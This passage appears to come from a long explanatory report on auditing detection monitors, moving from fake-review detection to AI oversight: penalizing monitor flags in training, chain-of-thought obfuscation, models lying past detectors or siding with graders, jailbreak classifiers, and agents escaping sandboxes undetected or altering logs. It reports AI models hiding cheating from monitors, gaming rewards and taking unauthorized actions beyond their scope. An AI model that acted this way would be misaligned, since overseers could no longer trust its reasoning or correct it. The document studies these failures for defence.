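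Auditors can estimate the number of missed items more precisely with the same effort by sampling some kinds of items more heavily and weighting the results to correct for it. Suppose 80,000 of the unflagged items scored just below the threshold and contain 4,000 of the 4,900 missed ones. Drawing 1,000 items from that group and 1,000 from the rest cuts the standard error by about a third compared with drawing 2,000 at random from all unflagged items. Auditors still need to sample the lower-scoring group, because a spammer who has adapted successfully will have items there.

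The auditors' own errors can be larger than the sampling error. If they recognize only half the bad items, the 10 they found represent 20, and recall is 65%. If they wrongly condemn one honest item in 200, they will find about 10 "bad" items in a sample that contains none. Reading the text alone isn't enough to avoid either error. Auditors need purchase records, account histories and links between accounts, and ideally some test items whose status the site knows but they don't. That takes time, but about 700,000 of Trustpilot's removals in 2025 weren't automated, so a site of that size could spare the time to study 2,000 reviews carefully.

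### Planted fakes and market prices

A site can also test its monitor by planting fake reviews. The site knows for certain that these reviews are fake, and the test measures how long detection takes, which an ordinary audit doesn't. If the monitor catches 160 of 200 planted reviews, its recall on that kind of fake is between about 74% and 85%. The staff who write the reviews may be less skilled than brokers or have different habits, so the figure can mislead in the same way as a test on reviews written by crowd workers. The site should also keep planted reviews off pages where customers might rely on them.

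Watching the market for fake reviews gives more realistic examples. The products that He and colleagues found through Facebook groups are useful because the researchers chose them without knowing whether Amazon's monitor had flagged them. A site that followed such groups could check how many of the advertised campaigns its own monitor had already flagged.

The price of a fake review is a cruder gauge, but it reflects what buyers and sellers know about the monitor. If posting a review costs a broker $5, then

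cost per lasting review = $5 / (1 − share removed)

which is $10 if the site removes half and $25 if it removes 80%. A broker who charges only for reviews that last has to raise the price as the monitor improves. A falling price is a warning, although cheaper writing software or lower demand could also explain it. Comparing prices for several sites helps, because those causes should affect all of them, while a change in one site's monitor should mostly affect its own price.

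The measure would hardly change on Amazon, because most sellers in the Facebook groups offered only a refund. The share of sellers who offer cash on top of the refund might respond more to enforcement.

### Retraining on the old monitor's catches

When an audit shows that recall has fallen, the operator can retrain the monitor on recent data. The easiest labeled examples to collect are the items the old monitor caught, but training only on those can give the new monitor the same blind spots.

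In the second audit, the monitor caught 18,000 bad items and missed 14,700. Suppose that 17,000 of the caught items were crude fakes and 1,000 were subtle, while 700 of the missed items were crude and 14,000 were subtle. If the builder labels every unflagged item as honest, 14 out of 15 subtle fakes in the training data will be labeled honest, and training on that data will lead the new monitor to rate subtle fakes as probably honest.

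Testing on those labels would not reveal the problem. A monitor that catches every crude fake and no subtle ones would find 17,000 of the 18,000 items labeled bad, so its recall would appear to be 94% when it was really 54%.

The random audit is the best protection, because the old monitor did not affect which unflagged items the auditors examined. Each of the 2,000 items represents 490 others, and a builder can weight them accordingly. But 30 bad examples are too few to teach a classifier much, so they are more useful in the final test. For training, the site can look for missed fakes through recruitment posts, customer complaints, and other reviews by accounts it has caught. Each source has its own bias, but they are unlikely to share all of the old monitor's blind spots. The builder should also keep examples of old tricks, because spammers may return to them.

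Before switching to a new monitor, the site can run it alongside the old one on the same traffic and label only the items on which they disagree. Suppose the new monitor alone flags 3,000 items, 2,400 of them bad, and the old one alone flags another 3,000, 1,500 of them bad. The new monitor catches 900 more bad items and wrongly flags 900 fewer honest ones. This comparison takes little labeling and doesn't require an estimate of total recall, but it can't detect fakes that both monitors miss, so the random audits have to continue after the switch.

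## Deciding whether a monitor's verdicts may shape a model's training

A review site can retrain its monitor but not the people who write fake reviews. An AI developer can retrain both the monitor and the model it monitors, and can use the monitor's flags to train the model not to misbehave. Researchers disagree about whether developers should do this, because the model may learn to evade the monitor instead.

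### Two ways to earn the same reward

The usual method is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, an automated grader scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. To bring in a monitor, the developer subtracts a penalty from any attempt it flags:

reward = task score − penalty × (1 if flagged, 0 if not)

The average penalty therefore depends on how often the monitor flags the model. Leaving false positives aside,

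flag rate = misbehavior rate × recall

Suppose the model misbehaves in 10% of attempts and the monitor catches 80% of those, so it flags 8% of all attempts. After training, it flags 0.8%, a rate that very different models would produce.

| | Misbehavior rate | Recall | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| After, if the model misbehaves less | 1% | 80% | 0.8% |
| After, if it misbehaves as often but less visibly | 10% | 8% | 0.8% |
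| After, with some of each | 4% | 20% | 0.8% |
| After, if it misbehaves more and hides it well | 16% | 5% | 0.8% |

All four outcomes cut the average penalty by the same amount. The task score can favor the wrong outcome, because cheating earns a model credit for tasks it couldn't solve, and a model that hides its cheating keeps that credit. Flag rates remain close even when false positives are included. If the monitor also flags 1% of harmless attempts, the flag rate is 1.79% for the model that now misbehaves less often and 1.70% for the one that misbehaves as often as before.

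Developers can tell these cases apart only with a measure that played no part in training. Investigators who thoroughly check 200 randomly chosen attempts, as in the audits of review sites, should find about 2 bad ones if the model reformed and 20 if it only became harder to catch. A second monitor can also help, but only if its recall has not fallen. Suppose training has lowered its recall from 80% to 50%, although the developer never used it in training. Its flag rate falls from 8% to 5%, and a developer who assumes that recall is unchanged will conclude that misbehavior has dropped to 6.25% when it is still 10%.

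### Penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought or CoT, before they act. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI reasoning model that was learning to write code and sometimes found ways to pass the tests without solving the problem. GPT-4o, a weaker model used as the monitor, detected this cheating far better when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the coding model's actions and output.

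Baker and colleagues then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. Under light training pressure, the agent cheated less and became more capable. Under heavier pressure, it still cheated at a significant rate, but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention. Cundy and Gleave (2025) point out in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* that Baker and colleagues used the true labels only for evaluation. Without that separate measure, the heavier pressure would have looked like a success.

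OpenAI adopted a policy against grading reasoning during training because of this result. Davies and Bearman (2026) likewise warn in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that penalizing particular content in a model's reasoning gives it a reason to hide bad intentions instead of dropping them. The damage would outlast training, because the developer would also want to read the model's reasoning after release.

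### When training on a detector produced honesty

Cundy and Gleave found that using a lie detector's verdicts in training can make a model more honest or teach it to evade the detector. They built 65,000 examples, each giving a model some background facts and a question, with one truthful and one deceptive reply. In one example, an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the model has records showing that an app recommended unsuitable content to children.

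They trained a lie detector on a model's internal activations, using a small set of examples with known labels, and then simulated reviewers who preferred a lie unless the detector caught it. An undetected lie was worth 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. If r is the detector's recall, the average lie is worth

2 × (1 − r) − 1 × r = 2 − 3r

which is less than 1 whenever recall is above a third. A model that couldn't tell which lies would get through should therefore have told the truth at any higher recall. In fact, when models learned from their own attempts, they lied in more than 85% of answers once recall fell below about 75%. At 70% recall the average lie is worth −0.1, so the models must have found lies that the detector tended to miss. (The arithmetic is approximate, because the rewards came from another model trained to imitate the reviewers.)

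| Detector's recall | How the model learned | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | From its own attempts | 8% |
| 57% | From its own attempts | 93% |
| 82% | From fixed pairs of answers | 15% |

The models in the bottom row were trained with a method that never showed them how their own attempts scored, so they had little chance to discover which lies work. They lied in fewer than 25% of answers at realistic levels of recall.

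A third influence was how far training let the model move from its starting point. Developers often subtract β × KL from the reward, where KL measures how far the new model's answers diverge from the original's. When the monitor's recall was around 70%, raising β pushed the rate of lying toward zero, while very low values produced about 90% undetected lies. The original model was already fairly honest, so keeping the new one close to it preserved that honesty. Cundy and Gleave doubt that a high β is practical for the largest models, because developers have been lowering β when they train models to reason.

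The detector was still somewhat useful after a model had learned to get past it. Answers from the deceptive model in the middle row scored below the threshold but often well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught many of them, though with more false positives. However, the detector always read the original model's activations, so the new model could mislead it only through what it wrote. A detector that reads the activations of the model in training could also be misled by changes in those activations.

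### Why an accurate monitor can still fail in training

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested that arrangement with Qwen3-4B, a small model that wrote no reasoning. Qwen could get full marks on their coding tasks by replacing the function that ran the tests. They used two kinds of monitor, a probe that read Qwen's activations and a larger language model that judged the code Qwen wrote. They trained Qwen ten times with each kind, changing the order of the problems. With a simple penalty for each flag, Qwen was still cheating at the end of most runs.

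They compared these monitors with artificial ones that knew the right answer but gave the wrong verdict at random. Artificial monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time worked at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. The rewards help to explain why. Code earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, and the calculation below assumes a penalty of 3. When cheating began to spread, an honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time,

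cheating earns 3 + 0.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

an honest attempt earns 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

so honesty pays better. Cheating becomes more profitable if recall falls below 75%. Random mistakes give the model nothing to learn, so recall stays at 90%. A real monitor's mistakes follow patterns, and as the model moves toward the cases the monitor gets wrong, recall can fall below that level however good it was at the start.

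With the probe, this happened in two stages. The model first favored kinds of cheating that the probe already scored as innocent. Later its activations changed, so the same text scored lower than it would have before training. Wong and colleagues consider the second stage more worrying because it may also mislead other tools that read activations. With the judge, the model's cheating attempts included more explanation that made them look legitimate.

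A monitor can suppress cheating during training and still become less reliable. Wong and colleagues trained a second probe on cheating from three earlier runs. When they repeated those runs with the problems in the same order, the model didn't cheat and the probe's readings stayed accurate. In seven runs with a new order, the probe still suppressed cheating, but its readings shifted as much as the original probe's.

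A judge's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how accurate it would stay. Four judges did about equally well on a fixed test, but the more capable ones generally lost less accuracy during training. Letting a judge reason before giving its verdict helped one model and hurt another.

### Designs that reduced real misbehavior

Making the penalty larger or more frequent suppressed cheating but shifted the probe's readings further. With the heaviest penalties, which rose in proportion to the probe's score, 40% of runs ended with the model giving only wrong answers. Very light penalties failed because the model could still get more reward overall by cheating, even with an occasional penalty.

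Wong and colleagues used these results to design better monitors for two other tasks. In one, a medical assistant could earn half marks by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. In the other, a model writing biographies could earn marks for detail by inventing facts. The researchers lowered the monitors' thresholds, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and used a more capable judge. When using probes, they left flagged attempts out of training instead of penalizing them. The table shows the change in misbehavior compared with training without a monitor.

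| Task and monitor | Simple penalty | Improved design |
|---|---|---|
| Medical chat, probe | No reduction | Down 22.4 points |
| Medical chat, judge | Some reduction | Down 23.2 points |
| Biographies, probe | No reduction | Down 9 points |
| Biographies, judge | No reduction | Down 86.2 points |

These are reductions in misbehavior itself, because Wong and colleagues measured it separately instead of counting flags. In medical chat, both improved designs brought misbehavior down to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with little or no loss in performance. The probe did badly on biographies because it caught only about 30% of the fabrications that emerged during the model's training, compared with 68% of the examples used to train the probe.

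The monitors weren't the only reason cheating fell. In the coding tasks, easier problems alone cut the share of unmonitored runs that ended in cheating from 100% to 60%, probably because the model could earn more reward by solving them. The experiments used one small model and loopholes that the researchers already understood. A developer facing an unknown kind of misbehavior couldn't measure it as precisely or tune a monitor to it as easily.

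### Pressure without a deliberate penalty

A monitor's verdicts can influence which model a developer ends up with even if they never enter the reward. Suppose a developer trains three versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest flags. Version A misbehaves in 10% of attempts and version B in 2%, and the monitor catches 80% of the misbehavior in both. Version C misbehaves in 12% of attempts, but the monitor catches only 10% of its misbehavior. The flag rates are 8%, 1.6% and 1.2%, so the developer releases C, even though it misbehaves most often.

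Leaving flagged attempts out of training is the same kind of selection on a smaller scale. Wong and colleagues found that doing so in the coding tasks kept the probe's readings from shifting, but models still learned the cheating that the probe had missed from the start. Excluding flagged attempts brought no benefit with judges.

Developers have also accidentally let models' reasoning influence the reward. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster ones. An automated check found this afterward. OpenAI found no clear loss in how well a monitor can detect misbehavior from the reasoning (monitorability), but said it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly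 accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function and affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains how OpenAI's checks could have missed serious damage. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. Suppose the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of those, and the grader marked it down only then. That would be

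0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

or 15 attempts in a million. The grader's average scores would barely change, and neither would a general test of monitorability. Yet the training run may have been large enough for those few attempts to teach the model to stop mentioning the goal. Redwood considered this unlikely, at perhaps 3%, and said OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the models. It also noted that a model that had stopped mentioning a goal might still reveal a harmful plan in its reasoning when it acted on one.

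Penalizing a model's output can make its reasoning less revealing, even if the reasoning itself isn't graded. Wong and colleagues cite this finding from Drori and colleagues' *Output supervision can obfuscate the chain of thought* (2026). A model produces its reasoning and output with the same weights, so a habit it learns in one can carry over to the other. Redwood thinks this spillover, or training new models on the outputs of older ones, could easily matter more than the small amount of accidental grading.

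Other choices add pressure without involving a monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) lists penalties for length, which encourage a model to compress its reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase a model's control over what its reasoning shows. More control makes it easier for a model to hide things, though it won't necessarily do so. Separately, models may come to need less visible reasoning as they become more capable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), written by researchers from several AI companies and outside groups, asks developers to consider how all their development decisions affect monitorability.

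### Models that side with their grader

Reinforcement learning may also change how a model responds to being judged. A model that aims to do what its developer intends and one that aims for a high score behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell them apart, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changed what models believed about the grader.

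Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader preferred one style of code and that users or the company's leadership preferred another. The second copy learned the reverse. If both copies follow the grader, each will write code in the style it learned the grader prefers, and the size of the difference between them shows how strongly the model follows the grader. The opposing preference matters because a model that learned only the grader's preference might reasonably assume that users shared it.

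They applied the test to four checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) from one run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, company leaders and an invented European law. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less, so the models weren't just becoming more sensitive to authority in general.

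The next test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the documents said the grader rewards | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the other checkpoint when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. If the model thought an evaluation was testing its honesty, the measured rate of broken promises could therefore be 9%, even though the same model would break its promise 87% of the time under another belief. Preventing this requires both keeping the measure out of training and having the model behave as it would if it didn't suspect a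 test.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues used models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they cheated. The average shift toward the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 points in the stronger case, based on gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in the other, based on Kimi K2.5. The o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks. It shows that the effect can occur in a real training run, but not how often or how strongly it occurs elsewhere. Training on false documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways.

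The study measured responses to graders in general and didn't make a misbehavior monitor's verdicts part of the reward. But Højmark and colleagues count a monitor as a kind of grader, and their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, warns that training against misbehavior may teach a model what is rewarded without changing what it prefers. If so, a penalty might improve a model's behavior only where the model expects a monitor.

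### Keep monitors out, or hold some back

Some researchers would keep monitors out of training. The case for this is strongest for monitors that read a model's reasoning, because they can detect intentions that its actions don't reveal. Baker and colleagues showed that penalizing what such a monitor flags can remove the evidence from the reasoning while the misbehavior continues. If the monitor isn't used in the reward, a drop in its flags is better evidence that the model has improved, though not proof, because training can still put indirect pressure on the reasoning.

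Leaving cheating unpenalized is also risky. In Wong's hardest coding tasks, every unmonitored run ended in cheating, and the models that Redwood trained to cheat sided much more with their graders. A developer who neither penalizes cheating nor addresses it in another way may therefore end up with a model that is more inclined to satisfy whoever checks it.

Developers can often use a monitor's flags to fix the training task instead of adding them to the reward. If a monitor shows that a model is replacing the tests, engineers can block changes to the tests and restart training. This works well for coding loopholes but less well for flattery or invented detail, where the problem is what graders like and there is no simple fix.

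The alternative is to train on some monitors and hold others back. Cundy and Gleave recommend this, along with using a training detector with recall above 90%, keeping the model close to an honest starting model, and choosing methods that don't let it explore freely. Their results and Wong's contradict the claim that training on a monitor always teaches evasion. But a held-back monitor can fail along with the one in the reward. In three of the coding runs, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge used in training and by 30 to 34% for three judges the model had never encountered. Wong and colleagues suggest that stronger judges or better prompts might have reduced these losses.

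A held-back monitor should therefore use different evidence, not just a different model reading the same text. If the training monitor reads an agent's report, the held-back monitor could use the system's own record of which tests ran. It seems reasonable to penalize coding agents for reports that such records contradict, as long as the developer keeps the monitor that reads reasoning out of the reward and checks it for spillover.

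*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes training that uses no monitor or labels. It rewards reasoning that helps a reader predict the model's own output. This training improved monitorability in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. One of them had been trained against a monitor. A developer could use the method to repair some of the damage from a penalty, but reasoning that better predicts a model's output may still leave out a rare and important fact.

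A held-back check also becomes less reliable each time the developer uses it to choose a model. Suppose every new version misbehaves but has a 10% chance of passing. A developer who keeps making versions until one passes has a 65% chance of accepting a bad one within ten tries, even if the earlier failures have no influence on later versions. The developer should decide in advance how many versions to test, and switch to a fresh check if they all fail.

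## Monitoring deployed AI models as models and users change

After a model is released, the developer's monitors have to handle changes in both the users and the model. Some users keep rewriting their requests until the model gives them something it should refuse. They are a lot like review brokers, who also know what they want and can try again after a failure. The model, which has no close counterpart in the review trade, changes because the developer replaces it every few months, and a new version may leave less evidence of misbehavior even if nobody intended that.

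### Users who keep trying

Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, monitor users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content, such as help with chemical weapons. They are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, requests designed to get past a model's safety training. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not discuss, then used language models to turn it into a large set of example requests and answers and trained the classifiers on them. When the rules change, Anthropic can generate new examples instead of waiting for real attacks.

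These examples are as artificial as the hotel reviews that crowd workers wrote for $1, but their labels are more reliable because instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whoever asks for them, while a fake review can be identical to one an honest customer would write.

Anthropic first had outsiders attack a prototype of its classifiers. According to NeuronFeed, 183 independent researchers spent more than 3,000 hours, by Anthropic's estimate, looking for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on many different forbidden questions. None of them found one that got answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic revised it. In a test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 machine-written attacks, the revised classifiers cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

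The 4.4% figure was measured on a fixed set of attacks. People who could adapt their attacks to the system did better, and Anthropic later reported that participants in its bug bounty, which paid people to break the classifiers, had found one universal jailbreak.

The first version of the classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. Because dangerous requests are rare, even that small increase can produce far more wrong refusals than correct ones. If 1 request in 10,000 is a real attack and the classifiers stop 95.6% of attacks, a million requests produce about 96 correct refusals and 3,800 additional wrong ones.

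*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the successor, which cut the wrong refusals to 0.05%, or about 500 in the same million. Anthropic had tested the old system further and found weaknesses that came from judging answers without the conversation around them, so the new classifier reads the whole exchange. A cheap classifier checks all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one. If the second stage costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

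cost of first stage + share sent on × 1

If the first stage uses 2% as much compute as the second and passes on 0.5% of traffic, the two together use 2.5%, or one-fortieth, of the compute needed to run the second on everything. These figures are invented, but the paper does report a 40-fold reduction. An abstract for the conference version of *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives 5.4-fold, probably because it leaves out the reduction from probes that read the model's activations. Two stages can also lower recall, because the second never checks what the first lets through. If the first catches 98% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, together they catch 93%.

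Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the new system, and Anthropic reported strong protection against universal jailbreaks. Outside evidence also suggests that such safeguards are improving. The UK government reports that expert testers at its AI Security Institute (AISI) needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak for an earlier generation of models and several hours for a later one, roughly a 40-fold increase. They still got past every system they tested.

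Making jailbreaks take longer to find is progress, but a jailbreak that is expensive to find can be copied for almost nothing, whereas a seller pays about $19 for every fake review. If an expert spends seven hours finding a jailbreak at $100 an hour and 1,000 people use it, each use costs 70 cents. How quickly the developer notices and blocks a shared jailbreak may therefore matter more than how long it took to find.

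### Models that need to write less down

Monitorability, as AISI uses the term, depends on the AI system as well as on the monitor. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) used a literature review and interviews with 25 experts to forecast how oversight might weaken. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) followed up with tests of new models before release and found that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

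A monitor that reads a model's reasoning depends on the model having to write it down. One test measured the difficulty of the math problems a model can solve without writing out any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No earlier model had solved problems that would take such a student more than about 6 minutes. These times indicate how hard the problems are, and the model may need only seconds to solve them.

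*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reaches a similar figure with a broader set of tasks. It estimates that the task length at which Astra succeeds half the time without written reasoning is probably 15 to 40 minutes of human work. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly all the tasks, so few were hard enough to show its limit. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

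AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Newer models did this better than older ones, but still had trouble leaving it out over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were instructed to do this, the test doesn't measure how often they would hide something unprompted.

### Actions without reasoning

In a third test, AISI asked models to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what an agent can reach. The monitor received the agent's actions but not its reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The rate for the newest model tested, code-named DERWENT, was 32%.

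These figures exclude runs in which the model refused. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, although AISI was testing a pre-release version without its usual safeguards. Undetected escapes therefore made up about 16% of all its runs (0.36 × 0.45).

The 45% also isn't the monitor's miss rate, because an attempt had to succeed as well as go unnoticed:

undetected escapes = share of attempts that succeed × share of successes that the monitor misses

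If the monitor always missed 75% of successful escapes and models went from succeeding in 20% of attempts to 60%, undetected escapes would rise from 15% to 45% of attempts with no change in the monitor's recall. A worsening monitor could also increase undetected escapes. Both would put the owner in more danger, but better sandboxes would help with more capable agents, while a failing monitor needs different evidence.

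凤凰网科技 reports that the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. A complicated escape puts more steps in the log, and some of those steps are hard to leave out. This fits the finding from fake reviews that signals tied to the goal are the hardest to avoid.

AISI's sandbox test doesn't measure how many more escapes a monitor would have caught by reading the reasoning. Other evidence suggests the difference can be large, as it was for the coding model that Baker and colleagues studied. *Monitoring Monitorability* likewise found that monitors with access to reasoning beat monitors that saw only actions in practical settings. It also found that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor, so models that write less reasoning may be harder to monitor.

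Astra appears to be such a model. Its system card, as quoted by The Stack, describes shorter reasoning that often omits or weakens "the evidence the monitor needs". Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors. Tomek Korbak, then on OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that monitoring of reasoning "has no good substitute now", and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that other methods can't yet fully replace it.

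In the worst cases that OpenAI reported, some of its agents tried to alter their own logs or weaken the monitoring of internal work, and their reasoning still showed what they were doing. But people find such cases partly by reading the agents' reasoning, so known incidents will overrepresent those in which the reasoning revealed the misbehavior.

### What makes reasoning less informative

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the causes at each stage of a model's development. They tracked how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well the models control what their reasoning contains. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability.

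Unwritten problem-solving improved as the underlying model got better at predicting text. The usual measure of that is perplexity:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one-eighth has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The link with unwritten reasoning makes sense because a model has to do some of the work internally to predict the answer to a problem before any working appears.

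draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link and asks every leading developer to publish both numbers. Perplexity is close to the main thing developers try to improve in the first stage of training, so a developer can hardly avoid this effect while still building better models the usual way.

Some architecture changes have the same effect. Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs text through the same layers several times and so does more computation before producing each word.

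The evidence on how well models can control their reasoning is less consistent. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at this, which the company considered good news for monitoring. Larger models did somewhat better, but control fell quickly with longer reasoning and with more post-training (the training that follows the first, text-prediction stage). Eight months later, Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, can increase control. Different training methods may have different effects. AISI's tests mostly support Wang and colleagues' more worrying result, but they also agree with OpenAI's finding that longer reasoning is harder to control.

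### Which changes are drift

Developers would want better text prediction even if monitors didn't exist, so any loss of evidence it causes is drift. Other changes happen because of the monitor. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that they were being monitored. When told about the monitor, Astra can control its reasoning in ways that reduce detection.

| Change | Drift or adaptation |
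|---|---|
| Better text prediction lets a model work more in its head | Drift |
| A new architecture does more computation per word | Drift |
| Reinforcement learning gives a model more control over its reasoning | Drift, unless the monitor's verdicts affect the reward |
| An agent writes less after learning about a monitor | Adaptation |
| Users start giving agents new kinds of work | Drift |
| Users rewrite requests that a classifier refused | Adaptation |

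Retraining a review site's detector on recent examples usually deals with drift. Retraining an AI monitor doesn't help much if the model no longer writes down the evidence. The developer then needs another source, such as activations or system logs, or has to change the model. A review site doesn't have that last option, because it can't retrain its reviewers to explain themselves. Bakker and Anwar proposed a training method that changes the model, and they found that it also made reasoning more useful to monitors in models that nobody had deliberately degraded.

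Developers can replay the same task, so they can separate drift from adaptation more clearly than review sites can. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 20 of 100 replays when it isn't told about a monitor and in 8 of 100 when it is. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only 1 or 2% of the time, so the agent is probably responding to the notice. Running the same test on the old and new versions shows how much each responds to the notice.

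A model may suspect that it is being monitored without being told, though. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning. If both sets of replays look like tests to the model, its behavior may differ little between them, even if it behaves differently in ordinary use.

### What METR found missing

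Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) explains why the company thinks catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely. Two of its reasons are that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities and that safeguards would probably mitigate most kinds of harm from known misalignment. An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors internal use of its models.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026. METR attributed this mainly to the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

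The last criticism is about whether the numbers would look any different if the monitor were failing, which is also what an audit of a review site tests. To show that they would, Anthropic needs good evidence of the monitor's recall on the kinds of misconduct the company worries about. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

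An argument that rests on limited capability also will not stay valid for long, because the next model will be more capable. If AISI's results hold up, that model may be harder to monitor too, so the two main reasons for reassurance could weaken together.

METR's review is also limited, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and they describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, although it made no redactions and METR didn't change its conclusions. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to know whether training has taught a model to do well on the tests that companies use. An evaluator with much better access would still face these problems,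 whereas an auditor of fake reviews at least knows what counts as a fake review.

### Rare misconduct and the logs that record it

Known cases of serious misconduct by AI agents are much rarer than known fake reviews. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during evaluations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup error had connected them.

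Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. It missed the fourth because its search for relevant transcripts had overlooked a set of them. Staff noticed the omission while gathering material for METR. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million (about 1.9%) that the search flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

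A fault in log collection had kept an incident from reaching a monitor that might well have caught it. Coverage, the share of activity that the monitor checks, therefore needs to be measured separately from recall. If a monitor has 90% recall but checks only 60% of sessions, it catches 54% of the misconduct, assuming misconduct is equally common in the sessions it doesn't check. The larger scan also has a weakness, because a Claude model did the detailed review and may make some of the same misjudgments that led other Claude models to misbehave.

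The same kind of conduct can be common in certain circumstances. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope in 9 of AISI's 43 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, affecting real people and organizations. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. The rate was 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 35%. An average over millions of unrelated sessions would be almost useless for estimating that risk.

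These runs also show why copies are a problem. Every copy of a model has the same tendency and can act on it whenever the same circumstances return. But this repetition also lets a developer study the tendency by running the task again.

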